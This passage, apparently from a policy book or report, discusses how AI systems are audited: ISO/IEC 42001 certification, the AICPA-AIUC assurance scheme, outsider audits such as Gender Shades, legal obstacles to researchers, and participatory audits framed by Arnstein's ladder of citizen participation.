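Part of the system needed for accredited audits already exists, though it serves a less ambitious purpose. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibility to named people, assess risks and effects on people, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can apply for a certificate, including the supermarket and its software vendor.

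ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. It supplements an older standard for bodies that certify management systems of all kinds. A national accreditation body, usually the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, checks the certifier against these requirements. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that ANAB accredited Aprio, a large accounting firm, to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 from April 2026.

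The system grew quickly. ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that received its own in May 2025. The first certifiers were accredited before the standard written for them was published.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers a management process, not the behaviour of any AI system. The standard sets no minimum impact ratio and no maximum error rate. The certifier reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its procedures. It does not have to run the model. A company could assess the risk of bias as its procedures require, accept a high risk and keep its certificate. The process still matters, because many failures happen when nobody is responsible for noticing them.

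### Accountants team up with an insurer

Accountants hope to do more than certify management. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main US accountants' body, and called accountants "uniquely positioned" to close the gap in trust. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* also argues that they have the necessary credibility and skills. This is about half right. Accountants know how to gather evidence, document a judgement and stay independent of a client, and they already hold licences that can be revoked, but few know how to elicit bad behaviour from a language model.

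For that part, the AICPA partnered in October 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call their product the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It combines two existing schemes, SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Under SOC 2, licensed accountants assess a company's controls over its information systems. AIUC-1 is AIUC's own standard for AI agents.

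Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 requires tests of the system itself. The Cloud Security Alliance, which contributes to the standard, says that certification requires quarterly red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. When KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for one of its agent platforms, it reported more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make the platform state falsehoods and to hijack it with malicious instructions. A buyer can learn something about that platform from the certificate, but nothing about KPMG's other AI products.

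The combined product therefore pairs professional accountants with technical testing, much as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests doing with teams from several organisations. The two schemes also have different histories and may not remain aligned. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, and ten days after the launch the AICPA was consulting on changes to the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

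AIUC's position is awkward, however, because it writes AIUC-1, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Outside auditors collect evidence and write the reports. In the ISO system, separate organisations write the standard, issue the certificates and accredit the certifiers. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. That does give them an incentive to test carefully, but only for harms that lead to claims, and a job applicant who never learns why an agent rejected her will not make a claim.

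### Britain starts with individuals

People other than accountants could also audit AI systems. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, a voluntary membership body, wants to organise algorithmic auditing as a profession in its own right, with its own standards. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance and decided to begin with a profession.

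One option was to certify particular procedures, such as a bias audit. The government thought this premature because experts still disagree about good practice, and a certificate could suggest a consensus that does not exist. Audit firms also combine procedures differently for each client, and certification can be slow and expensive. Under a comparable scheme for cybersecurity products, certification took an average of six months to a year, and many firms gave up because of the cost.

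The government's other option was to accredit AI assurance firms. It expected difficulty writing general requirements for firms whose work varies so much, and the shortage of standards was a further obstacle. It did not rule accreditation out, and it suggested that accredited certification of a firm's management system might be the most practical version for now.

The remaining option was to certify or register individual auditors. Customers could then see whether a firm employed qualified people, and aspiring auditors would know which training was worth paying for. The government proposed starting with auditors because auditing is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors need to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses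 are expensive and rarely of much practical use.

These are reasonable grounds, but they are mostly objections to the alternatives. If nobody agrees on what a good bias audit looks like, it is also hard to write an exam on how to do one. The government partly concedes this, since it thinks a regulator for the profession may be premature and wants the planned code of ethics and skills framework to come first. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours moving faster, perhaps because its main concern is frontier models, whose abilities can change a great deal in the time it takes to draft standards.

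### Trying out a method

A profession also needs a shared method. Kim and colleagues built one and tried it on two real systems. The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. A chart shows what each role is responsible for at every stage, from deciding whether to use AI to monitoring the finished system. The assessor then interviews these people and collects data, code and documents.

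Next, the assessor grades each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The process and its outcome get separate grades, since a careful team can still build a bad system. The final report recommends improvements and gives one of four overall verdicts. One verdict is that the assessor had too little access to judge, which keeps readers from mistaking a lack of evidence for a pass.

In the first trial, the researchers interviewed four people at a large private company about a tool that labelled business documents. They learned that managers had pushed for the project partly to show that the company was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool would work. Nobody had properly consulted the employees who were supposed to use it. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the company never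 deployed it. The researchers conclude that an assessment at the planning stage would have made the failure less costly, which is plausible, though they examined the project only after it had ended.

The second concerned a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. One of the seven people interviewed, an end-user, wanted to know how the tool affected people later on but had no way to find out. The researchers did not interview anyone seeking housing. The same end-user doubted that people seeking housing would understand the questions at all.

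Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, whom the researchers found partly through their own contacts, thought the method was sound and easy to learn. But one found it too general, and another thought it was less suited to general-purpose models. Several expected different assessors to reach different judgements, which is an argument for training them together.

These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but the test covered only part of the method. The researchers applied the method themselves and did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested the interviews much more than the grading of outcomes. The accounting firm PwC, which already offers AI assurance, provided part of the funding. It remains unknown whether the method improves AI systems, and Kim and colleagues say that finding out would take a randomised study over several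 years.

Getting companies to agree to audits may be harder than training the auditors. One of the experts, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for third-party assurance, because its own staff knew the business and the system better than an outsider would. An accredited profession would probably have little work unless the law required audits or customers and insurers insisted on them.

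## The case for auditors the company did not hire

Journalists, academics and campaigners have audited AI systems for years without being hired by the company or asking its permission. Raji and colleagues credit these outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm, in fields from tenant screening to public health. Lawsuits, congressional hearings, recalls and redesigns followed. Yet most of the policy proposals they reviewed in 2022 relied on audits that the company commissions and controls. Raji and colleagues argue that policy should also protect outsiders from retaliation and give them the access they lack.

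A hired auditor can be competent and still miss the harm that matters most. Companies tend to focus audits on what worries regulators and customers, or on what is easiest to measure. They can also control what the public learns from them. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. ORCAA reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

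The famous outsider audits show that outsiders can find serious harm, but they are much weaker evidence about how much hired auditors find. Commissioned audits are often confidential, so the public may never hear about an auditor who persuades a vendor to fix its hiring tool.

### Lessons from other industries

Raji and colleagues compared 13 existing audit schemes, in areas such as organic food, toys, company accounts and nursing homes, to work out what outside auditors need. They class ten of these as third-party. In six of the ten, the audited company picks and pays the auditor, who must hold some form of accreditation. In the other four, a public agency conducts the audit. All ten give the auditor privileged access, such as site visits, laboratory tests or patient records. Outside auditors of AI rarely get such access.

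The comparison also shows that calling something an "audit" guarantees little. Raji and colleagues think an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and has to do little afterwards.

Raji and colleagues' own design starts with the choice of what to audit. Anyone could report a harmful algorithm to a national incident database, and regulators would steer auditors towards the systems that attract repeated complaints. Complaints can be a good guide. In one analysis, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about things like street conditions, so an auditor who follows only complaints may neglect the people most at risk. People also can't complain about a system they have never heard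 of, and many of the supermarket's applicants are in that position, so Raji and colleagues also want public disclosure of the algorithms in use.

The auditor should then ask a question narrow enough to answer, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the US Fair Housing Act, rather than a vague one like "Is there bias?"

A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay for the audit, so that the auditor doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. An oversight board could discipline bad auditors and bar any auditor from selling other services to the companies it audits.

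Raji and colleagues also want accreditation, which brings them closer to the supporters of an accredited profession than the title *Outsider Oversight* suggests. They prefer it to state licensing, which tends to shrink the supply of practitioners. They differ from those supporters mainly in wanting to admit public interest groups, law firms and journalists. They would revoke the credentials of anyone who sold a company's information to a competitor or failed to keep its data secure. That rule would reassure companies, but some newspapers would surely refuse a credential that another body could take away.

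A credential would give auditors access. Companies often object that outsiders would expose trade secrets. Raji and colleagues respond by citing NIST, which protects companies' face recognition models by testing them through a custom interface. An oversight board could vet auditors for similar arrangements elsewhere.

After the audit, the report would go into a register, with a summary available to the public or to people who pass a vetting process. Companies might get time to fix a problem before it is made public. The US accounting board already keeps certain defects at audit firms private if the firm corrects them within 12 months. Auditors should also come back, because repeated audits revealed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

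This part of the design is rather weak, because publication alone does not oblige a company to fix anything. It relies on customers, courts and regulators to react, and the evidence on disclosure that Raji and colleagues cite is mixed. Restaurant hygiene grades, for example, suffered from grade inflation and drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. A newspaper investigation sets no deadline for a response, but the EU's Digital Services Act does for the yearly audits that large platforms must commission. Hartmann and colleagues explain that a platform has one month to act on an auditor's recommendations, and must justify any it rejects and say what it will do instead.

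### Testing whether publicity changes companies

The best-known test of the case for outside auditors is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which audited software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The two existing sets of test photographs it examined were unsuitable because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. A product could fail badly on darker-skinned women and still earn a high average score.

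Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with a high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers classed the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They ran the portraits through each product in April and May 2017.

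All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%. For lighter-skinned men, the highest error rate was 0.8%. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have contributed to the gap. To check, the researchers looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were good and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody in the other groups.

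*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. For comparison, the paper also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Product and year of test | Error rate, everyone | Error rate, darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017 | 6.3% | 20.8% |
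| Face++, 2017 | 10.0% | 34.5% |
| IBM, 2017 | 12.1% | 34.7% |
| The same three, 2018 | Down by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points | Down by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points |
| Amazon, 2018 | 8.7% | 31.4% |
| Kairos, 2018 | 6.6% | 22.5% |

Given drops that large, none of the three named companies can have had an error rate much above 17% for darker-skinned women after the audit. Amazon's was nearly twice that, and its results were similar to those of the named companies before the audit.

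This is good evidence that publicity worked, but not proof. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Five companies make a small sample. The portraits were public, so a company could have tuned its product to them without improving it as much for everyone else. Buolamwini was also measuring the effect of her own audit. And Gebru was at Microsoft Research when the first paper appeared, so even this standard example of an outside audit had a co-author who worked for one of the audited companies. Still, three companies reduced the same embarrassing error within months of its publication, and it is hard to believe that publication played no part.

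The figures in both audits describe products from 2017 and 2018, but the audits' influence lasted longer. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) report in *The Fall of an Algorithm* that many organisations cited Gender Shades when they later suspended the sale or use of face recognition. Raji and colleagues say that it also informed an industry standard for facial analysis, and that NIST had run its regular face recognition test for years without measuring differences between demographic groups until Gender Shades drew attention to them.

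A company can also use this kind of audit to its own advantage. The face recognition company Clearview AI claimed 100% accuracy across all demographic groups, using a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The claim did not address the legal actions over how Clearview had obtained people's photographs, and many of its critics would object to the product even if it never made a mistake.

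### What brings an algorithm down

Critics like these want the owner to stop using the system altogether. Johnson and colleagues used news reports, court documents and other public sources to reconstruct 40 such campaigns, in fields including policing, welfare, hiring and chatbots. In 24 of them, at least one organisation had abandoned the algorithm by the time of the study.

Large audits of a specific system were highly effective at getting that system abandoned. Most tested the system's outputs, but some outside auditors could not run the system themselves and found other ways to assess it. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients. The groups and researchers used these assessments to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change the patients' care before the state adopted it.

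Other critics investigated the people behind the system. Students at Carnegie Mellon University used a public records request to show that Pittsburgh had introduced predictive policing without properly consulting the neighbourhoods concerned. Press coverage often led to faster responses. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, it decided to halt the pilot.

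Products with many direct users were taken out of use faster than systems that organisations use to make decisions about other people. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot can post a screenshot that evening, but a person whose benefits shrink may not know that an algorithm was involved, and going to court can take years. Lawyers for people on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over one algorithm in Idaho. On this evidence, the supermarket's hiring tool would probably stay in use for a long time.

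Abandoning a system also does not always end its use or undo its effects. After the Los Angeles police stopped using the predictive policing software PredPol, its maker renamed itself and kept selling to other cities. In most of the cases where owners dropped a system already in use, they did not revisit the decisions it had influenced.

The sample is biased towards campaigns that attracted journalists, because Johnson and colleagues picked cases with plenty of public documentation. An audit that everybody ignored would probably not appear. Public sources may also leave out the owner's real reasons, such as cost. The study is therefore more useful for understanding how outsiders succeed than for estimating how often they do.

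### Obstacles and remedies

Suppose a journalist wants to audit the supermarket's hiring tool. Only the recruiters see the scores. She could send in invented applications and see who gets a call, but the website's terms of service may forbid it, and the vendor could threaten to sue.

Legal threats against outside auditors are common enough to cause concern. Researchers at New York University received a cease-and-desist demand while studying how Facebook delivers advertisements. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, shut down a project on Instagram's algorithm after legal threats from Facebook. Clearview subpoenaed civil society groups that were scrutinising it. American researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that companies can invoke against people who scrape (automatically collect) data from websites. Twitter and Reddit have also made outside research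 harder by raising the price of the data feeds researchers relied on.

Hartmann and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would legally protect researchers, non-profits and journalists from retaliation when they audit in good faith. To qualify, an auditor would have to follow established standards and report the findings accurately. But Hartmann and colleagues value outside auditors partly because they can examine new technology before anyone has written standards for it. In those cases, a company could argue that the auditor had no established standard to follow and so had no protection.

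They also want a legal right to scrape, and at least black-box access for researchers, with no accreditation required. Requiring companies to provide a testing interface would be better still, though people could abuse it to use a paid product for free.

The European Union's Digital Services Act partly supports outside audits by letting "vetted researchers" request data that the largest platforms do not publish. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they need the data to study a systemic risk and publish their results free of charge. These rules suit universities but can exclude newspapers and campaign groups, even though such groups did several of the audits that made the case for access. Hartmann and colleagues asked the European Commission to include these groups when it wrote the detailed rules.

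The EU AI Act has no equivalent, even for academics. Since most providers of high-risk systems may assess themselves, a hiring tool could be sold across Europe without any outsider having a right to examine it. Hartmann and colleagues want lawmakers to amend the Act so that researchers and civil society can get access to high-risk systems and their data. They also want audit results to be published by default, whistleblowers to be protected and public money to pay for some of the work.

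Outsiders who find a fault also need somewhere to report it. Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to strangers who find security holes. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, describe similar bounties for algorithmic bias, and Twitter has tried one. Raji and colleagues would prefer a public body to run them, which makes sense because a company that runs its own bounty can decide which faults count. People who report faults also need a safe harbour, because the journalist who reports one in the hiring tool may reveal to the vendor that she broke its terms.

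Confidential reporting also has a drawback. Johnson and colleagues found that complaints settled in private were less likely than those settled in public to lead to a system being fixed or abandoned. Security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, because criminals could exploit it, but there is usually less reason to keep discrimination quiet.

### Objections to relying on outsiders

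Outside auditors can test only the systems they can access. Buolamwini and Gebru could test Microsoft, IBM and Face++ because all three offered public demonstrations. They left out Google, which had no publicly available gender classifier at the time. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny might therefore keep its products hard to test. Systems the public cannot see, such as those that score job applicants or flag welfare claims, are much harder for outsiders to audit, and they can affect people's lives far more than a photo app.

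Even when outsiders can test a system, they rarely see how it works inside or how customers use it. Vecchione and colleagues warn that audit studies often capture only a "thin slice" of a longer process. A hiring tool may treat applicants equally while the recruiters who read its shortlist do not. It can also be unclear what a fair test would be. The ACLU found that Amazon's face recognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety uses. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting. The ACLU had a point, since many customers never change a default, but only someone who could see how police forces had configured the software could have settled the dispute.

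Outsiders also answer to nobody in particular for the quality of their work. A hired auditor who gets it badly wrong can lose clients or face a lawsuit, and an accredited one could lose the accreditation. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they had access to the same assets. Many other people then described similar experiences. These complaints from ordinary users were much less rigorous than Gender Shades, and they show that an accusation can spread widely before anybody checks it. They were still useful, because they prompted New York's financial regulator to investigate. The regulator eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing.

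A more careful outsider could still mislead people by trying many measures of fairness and publishing only the worst result. Hartmann and colleagues reply that other researchers would quickly check the claim, and that civil society groups have reputations to protect. Their reply is persuasive when anyone can test the product, but less so when the company has since updated the system or closed off access, or when nobody has the money to repeat the work.

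Cost is also a problem. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that relying on outsiders shifts the burden of finding harm from companies to researchers and affected communities, who often lack the resources to do it. Hartmann and colleagues agree that outsiders need proper funding and suggest that governments could choose which researchers receive it. That would keep companies from choosing their critics, but it would give governments some say over who investigates systems that public authorities used, such as Oregon's and Pittsburgh's.

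## The case for giving affected communities a say in the audit

Journalists and academics who audit a system without an invitation usually decide for themselves what to look for, as hired auditors do. Supporters of participatory audits want the people subject to the system to share in those decisions. They argue that affected people notice harms that nobody else looks for, and that deciding what counts as a harm takes more than technical skill. They also expect a company to find it harder to steer an audit when affected people hold some power over it. *All Eyes on the Ranker* points out that participatory audits aim to hold somebody to account, whereas in participatory design users help to improve a product.

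### Knowing where to look

An auditor testing the supermarket's hiring tool will probably compare selection rates by sex and ethnic group. Suppose the tool also scores video interviews and treats long pauses as a sign of poor communication. An applicant who stammers will do badly, and the comparison won't reveal why. Adding a category for stammering may not help, because few applicants stammer and fewer still tell the vendor. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that pymetrics' chief science officer, when asked about transgender and intersex people, said that clients had no legal duty to check for disparities in very small groups and that small samples were a problem. But someone who stammers could suggest testing how the tool scores pauses, even before the auditor had collected any data.

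*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes city planners in Denver who misread a neighbourhood in a similar way. They saw that local shops overcharged poor residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the same shops gave them credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. The planners and residents then agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

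*Democratizing AI* (Gilman, 2023) describes a more recent case, in which a man who had lost his food service job had trouble claiming unemployment insurance because the state's identity checks did not fully work on a smartphone. About a third of low-income Americans get online by smartphone, so a trial with a few claimants would probably have exposed the problem.

For *Queering the Audits* (2026), Pranav, Valentine and colleagues held a workshop in which 16 queer attendees at an AI conference examined four kinds of system, including software that removes sexually explicit images from social media. The participants wanted to know who had defined "sexually explicit", and feared that the software would remove pictures of drag performers whatever the context. A system could do this and still have high overall accuracy. However, the researchers did not compare the workshop with an expert audit,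 and acknowledge that they can't show experts would have missed these harms. Experiments with lay auditors provide better evidence on that point.

### Deciding which harms count

Affected people might deserve a say even if they told the auditor nothing new. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of capable applicants, and 20% of those over 50. A statistician can estimate these figures but has no special authority to declare them tolerable. Somebody also has to choose between measures of fairness, because "you can't be fair according to all metrics at the same time," as Reid Blackman, who runs an ethics consultancy, told the interviewers for *Who Audits the Auditors?*. Gilman argues that people don't need to know how to build an algorithm to have a view on what it should do to them.

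Some people object to an AI system being used at all. In 2019 a landlord in Brooklyn planned to replace tenants' keys with face recognition. The tenants worried that it would work badly for women and people of colour, and that the landlord would use the data to evict them. A more accurate system would not have addressed the worry about eviction. The landlord dropped the plan after protests and a formal legal complaint.

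Elected lawmakers set limits on these choices, and a panel of applicants couldn't waive the law against discrimination. But laws rarely specify how much error is acceptable, which leaves the vendor or the auditor to decide. Elected bodies can also neglect some of the people they represent. Arnstein recounts a dispute in which Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that city councils already represented poor neighbourhoods. Adam Walinsky answered with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant in New York, which had 450,000 residents and received no urban renewal money in the programme's first 15 years.

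For frontier models, the argument from values is probably stronger than the argument from knowledge. Everyone could be a victim of an AI-assisted biological weapon, but most people have no special insight into how to test for that risk, and the tests have to stay secret. How much risk of such an attack to accept is still a choice about values, and that calls for public decisions about the audit criterion more than public participation in the tests.

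### Keeping the company from steering the audit

A vendor that hires an auditor can narrow the scope, keep the report private or ignore it. Unlike the auditor, the people the system assesses, such as applicants, can object without risking a fee. They may also have evidence that the vendor would not hand over. Drivers made the data collection possible and helped set the research questions for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay. The researchers then designed measures around the drivers' concerns instead of using standard measures of fairness.

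Few professional auditors seem to involve affected communities. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini compiled a list of 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing. They interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit. Of the 46 auditors who answered the question about involving the people most at risk of harm, 19 called it critical. Only two linked to documentation of such involvement.

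Confidentiality agreements may explain part of this gap. The survey also concentrated on professionals, mostly in the United States, so it left out many community-led audits, and it predates the audit requirements now in force in New York and the EU. But it suggests that auditors who support participation in principle often don't practise it. It also shows why power matters, since 80% of the auditors surveyed had recommended changes that nobody made.

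The paper recommends mandatory independent audits against clear standards, notice to people when an algorithm helps to decide about them, and publication of key findings. It also recommends that auditors consider real-world harm, including through standard incident reports. These four ideas had broad support. Auditors disagreed more about formally evaluating and perhaps accrediting auditors (75 respondents ranked accreditation last among 13 regulatory options) and about directly involving the people most at risk. An internal audit lead at a social media company had seen plenty of sticky notes at workshops but had never seen a model changed because of them. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, thought involvement required more than a town hall meeting and often meant "taking the train down there, and sitting with folks".

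### Lessons from testing for discrimination

Researchers and communities once worked together much more closely, as Vecchione and colleagues show in their history of discrimination testing. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups organised surveys of race relations in which residents trained by researchers did the interviewing. Federal law did not yet protect civil rights, so the groups relied on persuasion, and sometimes met the organisations they had audited to discuss the results. In the 1970s, the US housing department worked with community groups on large tests in which people posed as prospective tenants and buyers. The tests revealed widespread discrimination against Black people and influenced federal policy.

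Academics later turned from live testers to fictitious applications, so residents no longer had a role. In one well-known study, researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four CVs each and found that employers were much less likely to call back Black applicants. This method gave researchers more control, because two live testers never match perfectly. It was also cheaper than a community partnership, which did little for an academic's career.

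It could also leave them with less useful results. Many of these studies send different applications to different employers and compare the averages, which can prove that employers discriminate without identifying any who do. Vecchione and colleagues quote a description of this as "villainy without villains". A community that wants to confront a particular employer needs to know which one discriminates. An audit of one hiring tool avoids this problem, since everyone knows whose tool it is.

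The history suggests that rigour and community involvement compete for time and money, and that involvement tends to get less of both unless somebody deliberately protects it. Volunteers may choose unrepresentative cases or record them badly. One compromise is to draw ideas for tests from applicants' experiences and have researchers run the controlled tests. Applicants can also describe what happened to them, which may persuade legislators more than an impact ratio.

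### Consultation and control

A vendor could invite applicants to a workshop and then change nothing. Arnstein devised her ladder to distinguish this kind of consultation from real power. Her examples came from American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, but the eight rungs also apply to the hiring tool.

| Rung | What the vendor might do |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Put applicants on a powerless advisory board and advertise their support |
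| 2. Therapy | Coach rejected applicants to perform better for the software |
| 3. Informing | Tell applicants that software scores their interviews |
| 4. Consultation | Survey applicants, with no promise to act on the answers |
| 5. Placation | Give two applicants seats on an audit committee that can easily outvote them |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate the audit's scope and criterion with an applicants' organisation |
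| 7. Delegated power | Give that organisation most of the seats on the committee |
| 8. Citizen control | Leave the organisation to run the audit with its own budget |

Arnstein calls the two lowest rungs of her ladder of citizen participation non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Informing and consulting people can be good first steps, but she objects when officials stop there. Surveys can also mislead. Poor mothers kept telling surveyors they wanted playgrounds, but most did not know what else they could ask for. They might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. Similarly, applicants who are asked only about the length of the video interview may not think to ask for a human interviewer.

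Whether an arrangement is a partnership depends on more than how many seats residents hold. Residents of a Philadelphia neighbourhood won only five of the eleven seats on a planning committee. But the committee had to settle any differences with the residents' organisation before it could send a plan to the city council, which kept the final veto. The organisation also received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and for its leaders' time at meetings.

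### Who decides at each stage

Applicants may have real power over some decisions in an audit but not others. The first decision is what to audit. The vendor might offer only the software that ranks written applications for audit, while applicants care more about the video interview or whether the supermarket should use such a tool at all. Gilman recommends involving people before an organisation becomes attached to a plan. If applicants join after the vendor and auditor have signed a contract, they will probably have to accept its scope.

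Affected communities could then negotiate the criterion, including which groups to compare and which errors matter most. It matters a great deal who writes the options. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) notes that critics use the term "pseudo-participation" for processes in which people only choose among options that others have prepared. Outsiders may also leave out a standard that matters locally. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) worked with teachers in Hawai'i who wanted to trace the genealogy of an AI system's sources because genealogy is central to Hawaiian culture, something an ordinary accuracy test would not cover.

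During testing, people who stammer could record sample interviews, and applicants in Europe could request their records under data protection law and pool them. The auditor needs enough control over testing to keep the results comparable, but participants should decide whether to take part and what happens to their recordings. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) treats informedness, consent and agency as the ideals of meaningful participation, and a volunteer who doesn't know where her video will end up is at least not fully informed.

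Whether the tool passes is partly a judgement about how much error to accept, so the applicants' organisation could vote on that verdict or have the right to publish a dissent. The auditor should report the measurements whether or not the applicants like them, because a vote can't change an error rate.

The vendor must then repair the tool, offer another kind of interview or withdraw the product. If applicants can only recommend one of these, that is still just consultation. A contract could set a deadline for the vendor's response. A stricter one could bar the supermarket from using the tool until the organisation agrees that the vendor has fixed it, but few vendors would sign that voluntarily.

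Participants also need practical support throughout. Gilman's list includes meetings outside working hours, transport, food, childcare and plain language. She cites research on environmental programmes in which technical advisers for affected people increased public confidence and led to better decisions.

### Objections and replies

Most applicants for supermarket jobs don't know one another, so it is unclear who could speak for them. People who attend public hearings tend to have more money and free time. The 16 participants in the study by Pranav and colleagues all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers do not present them as representative. Delgado and colleagues found that some projects use stand-ins for affected people, including algorithmic ones.

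Supporters can reply that membership organisations are at least answerable to their members, and that organisers can select participants by lot. How representative the participants must be also depends on their task. One applicant can show that the software misreads a stammer, but she can't decide for everyone how many errors are acceptable.

Participation also takes work, often from people with little time or money. Arnstein quotes a woman who complained that the surveyor earned $3 an hour while "my washing doesn't get done that day". Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, want organisations to ask for consent and offer compensation. Compensation is fair, but participants who depend on the vendor for money could become as reluctant to offend it as a hired auditor, so paying them from an independent fund would be safer.

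The best-supported objection is that participation is often for show, which Sloane and colleagues call "participation-washing". Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 papers on participatory AI, interviewed 12 of their authors, and found that most projects consulted people on details instead of letting them make key decisions. *Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) reached a similar conclusion using its own ladder of participation. Both studies looked mainly at the design of AI, but there is little reason to expect vendors to share more power over audits, which can embarrass them. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and classed only six as participatory audits, though the catalogue does not cover every project.

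Better records would make token participation easier to spot. Mushkani proposes that projects document who took part and at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached the people deciding. A vendor that wrote only "we engaged stakeholders" would not meet this standard. If the vendor won't give applicants any influence, applicants may do better not to take part, because their presence would make the audit look more legitimate than it is.

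Affected people also disagree with each other. The video interview that disadvantages a person with a stammer may help someone with dyslexia who struggles with written forms. If the supermarket has ten vacancies, improving one group's chances will reduce somebody else's. An expert auditor faces the same conflict and may settle it without telling anyone. A participatory audit can at least publish the disagreement, and sometimes the solution is easy, such as letting applicants choose the kind of interview. When it isn't, giving the community control just leaves its members to argue among themselves. Arnstein took seriously the warning that opportunists who gained power this way could be as disdainful of poor people as the officials they replaced.

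## The case for public inspectors, and the case against mandatory audits

An organisation of job applicants can bargain with the vendor of a hiring tool, but unlike a government, it can't make the vendor hand over documents or take the tool off the market. Some people therefore want public officials to check AI systems, much as health inspectors check restaurant kitchens. They think checking compliance with public values is too important to leave to firms hired by the companies they audit. Opponents of mandatory audits also doubt today's private auditors, but they conclude that governments should not yet force anyone to use them.

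### How audit laws favour the big accounting firms

A law that requires outside audits also creates a market for them. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, think the most likely winners are the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Their paper examines two laws on online platforms, the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, along with companies' responses to official consultations.

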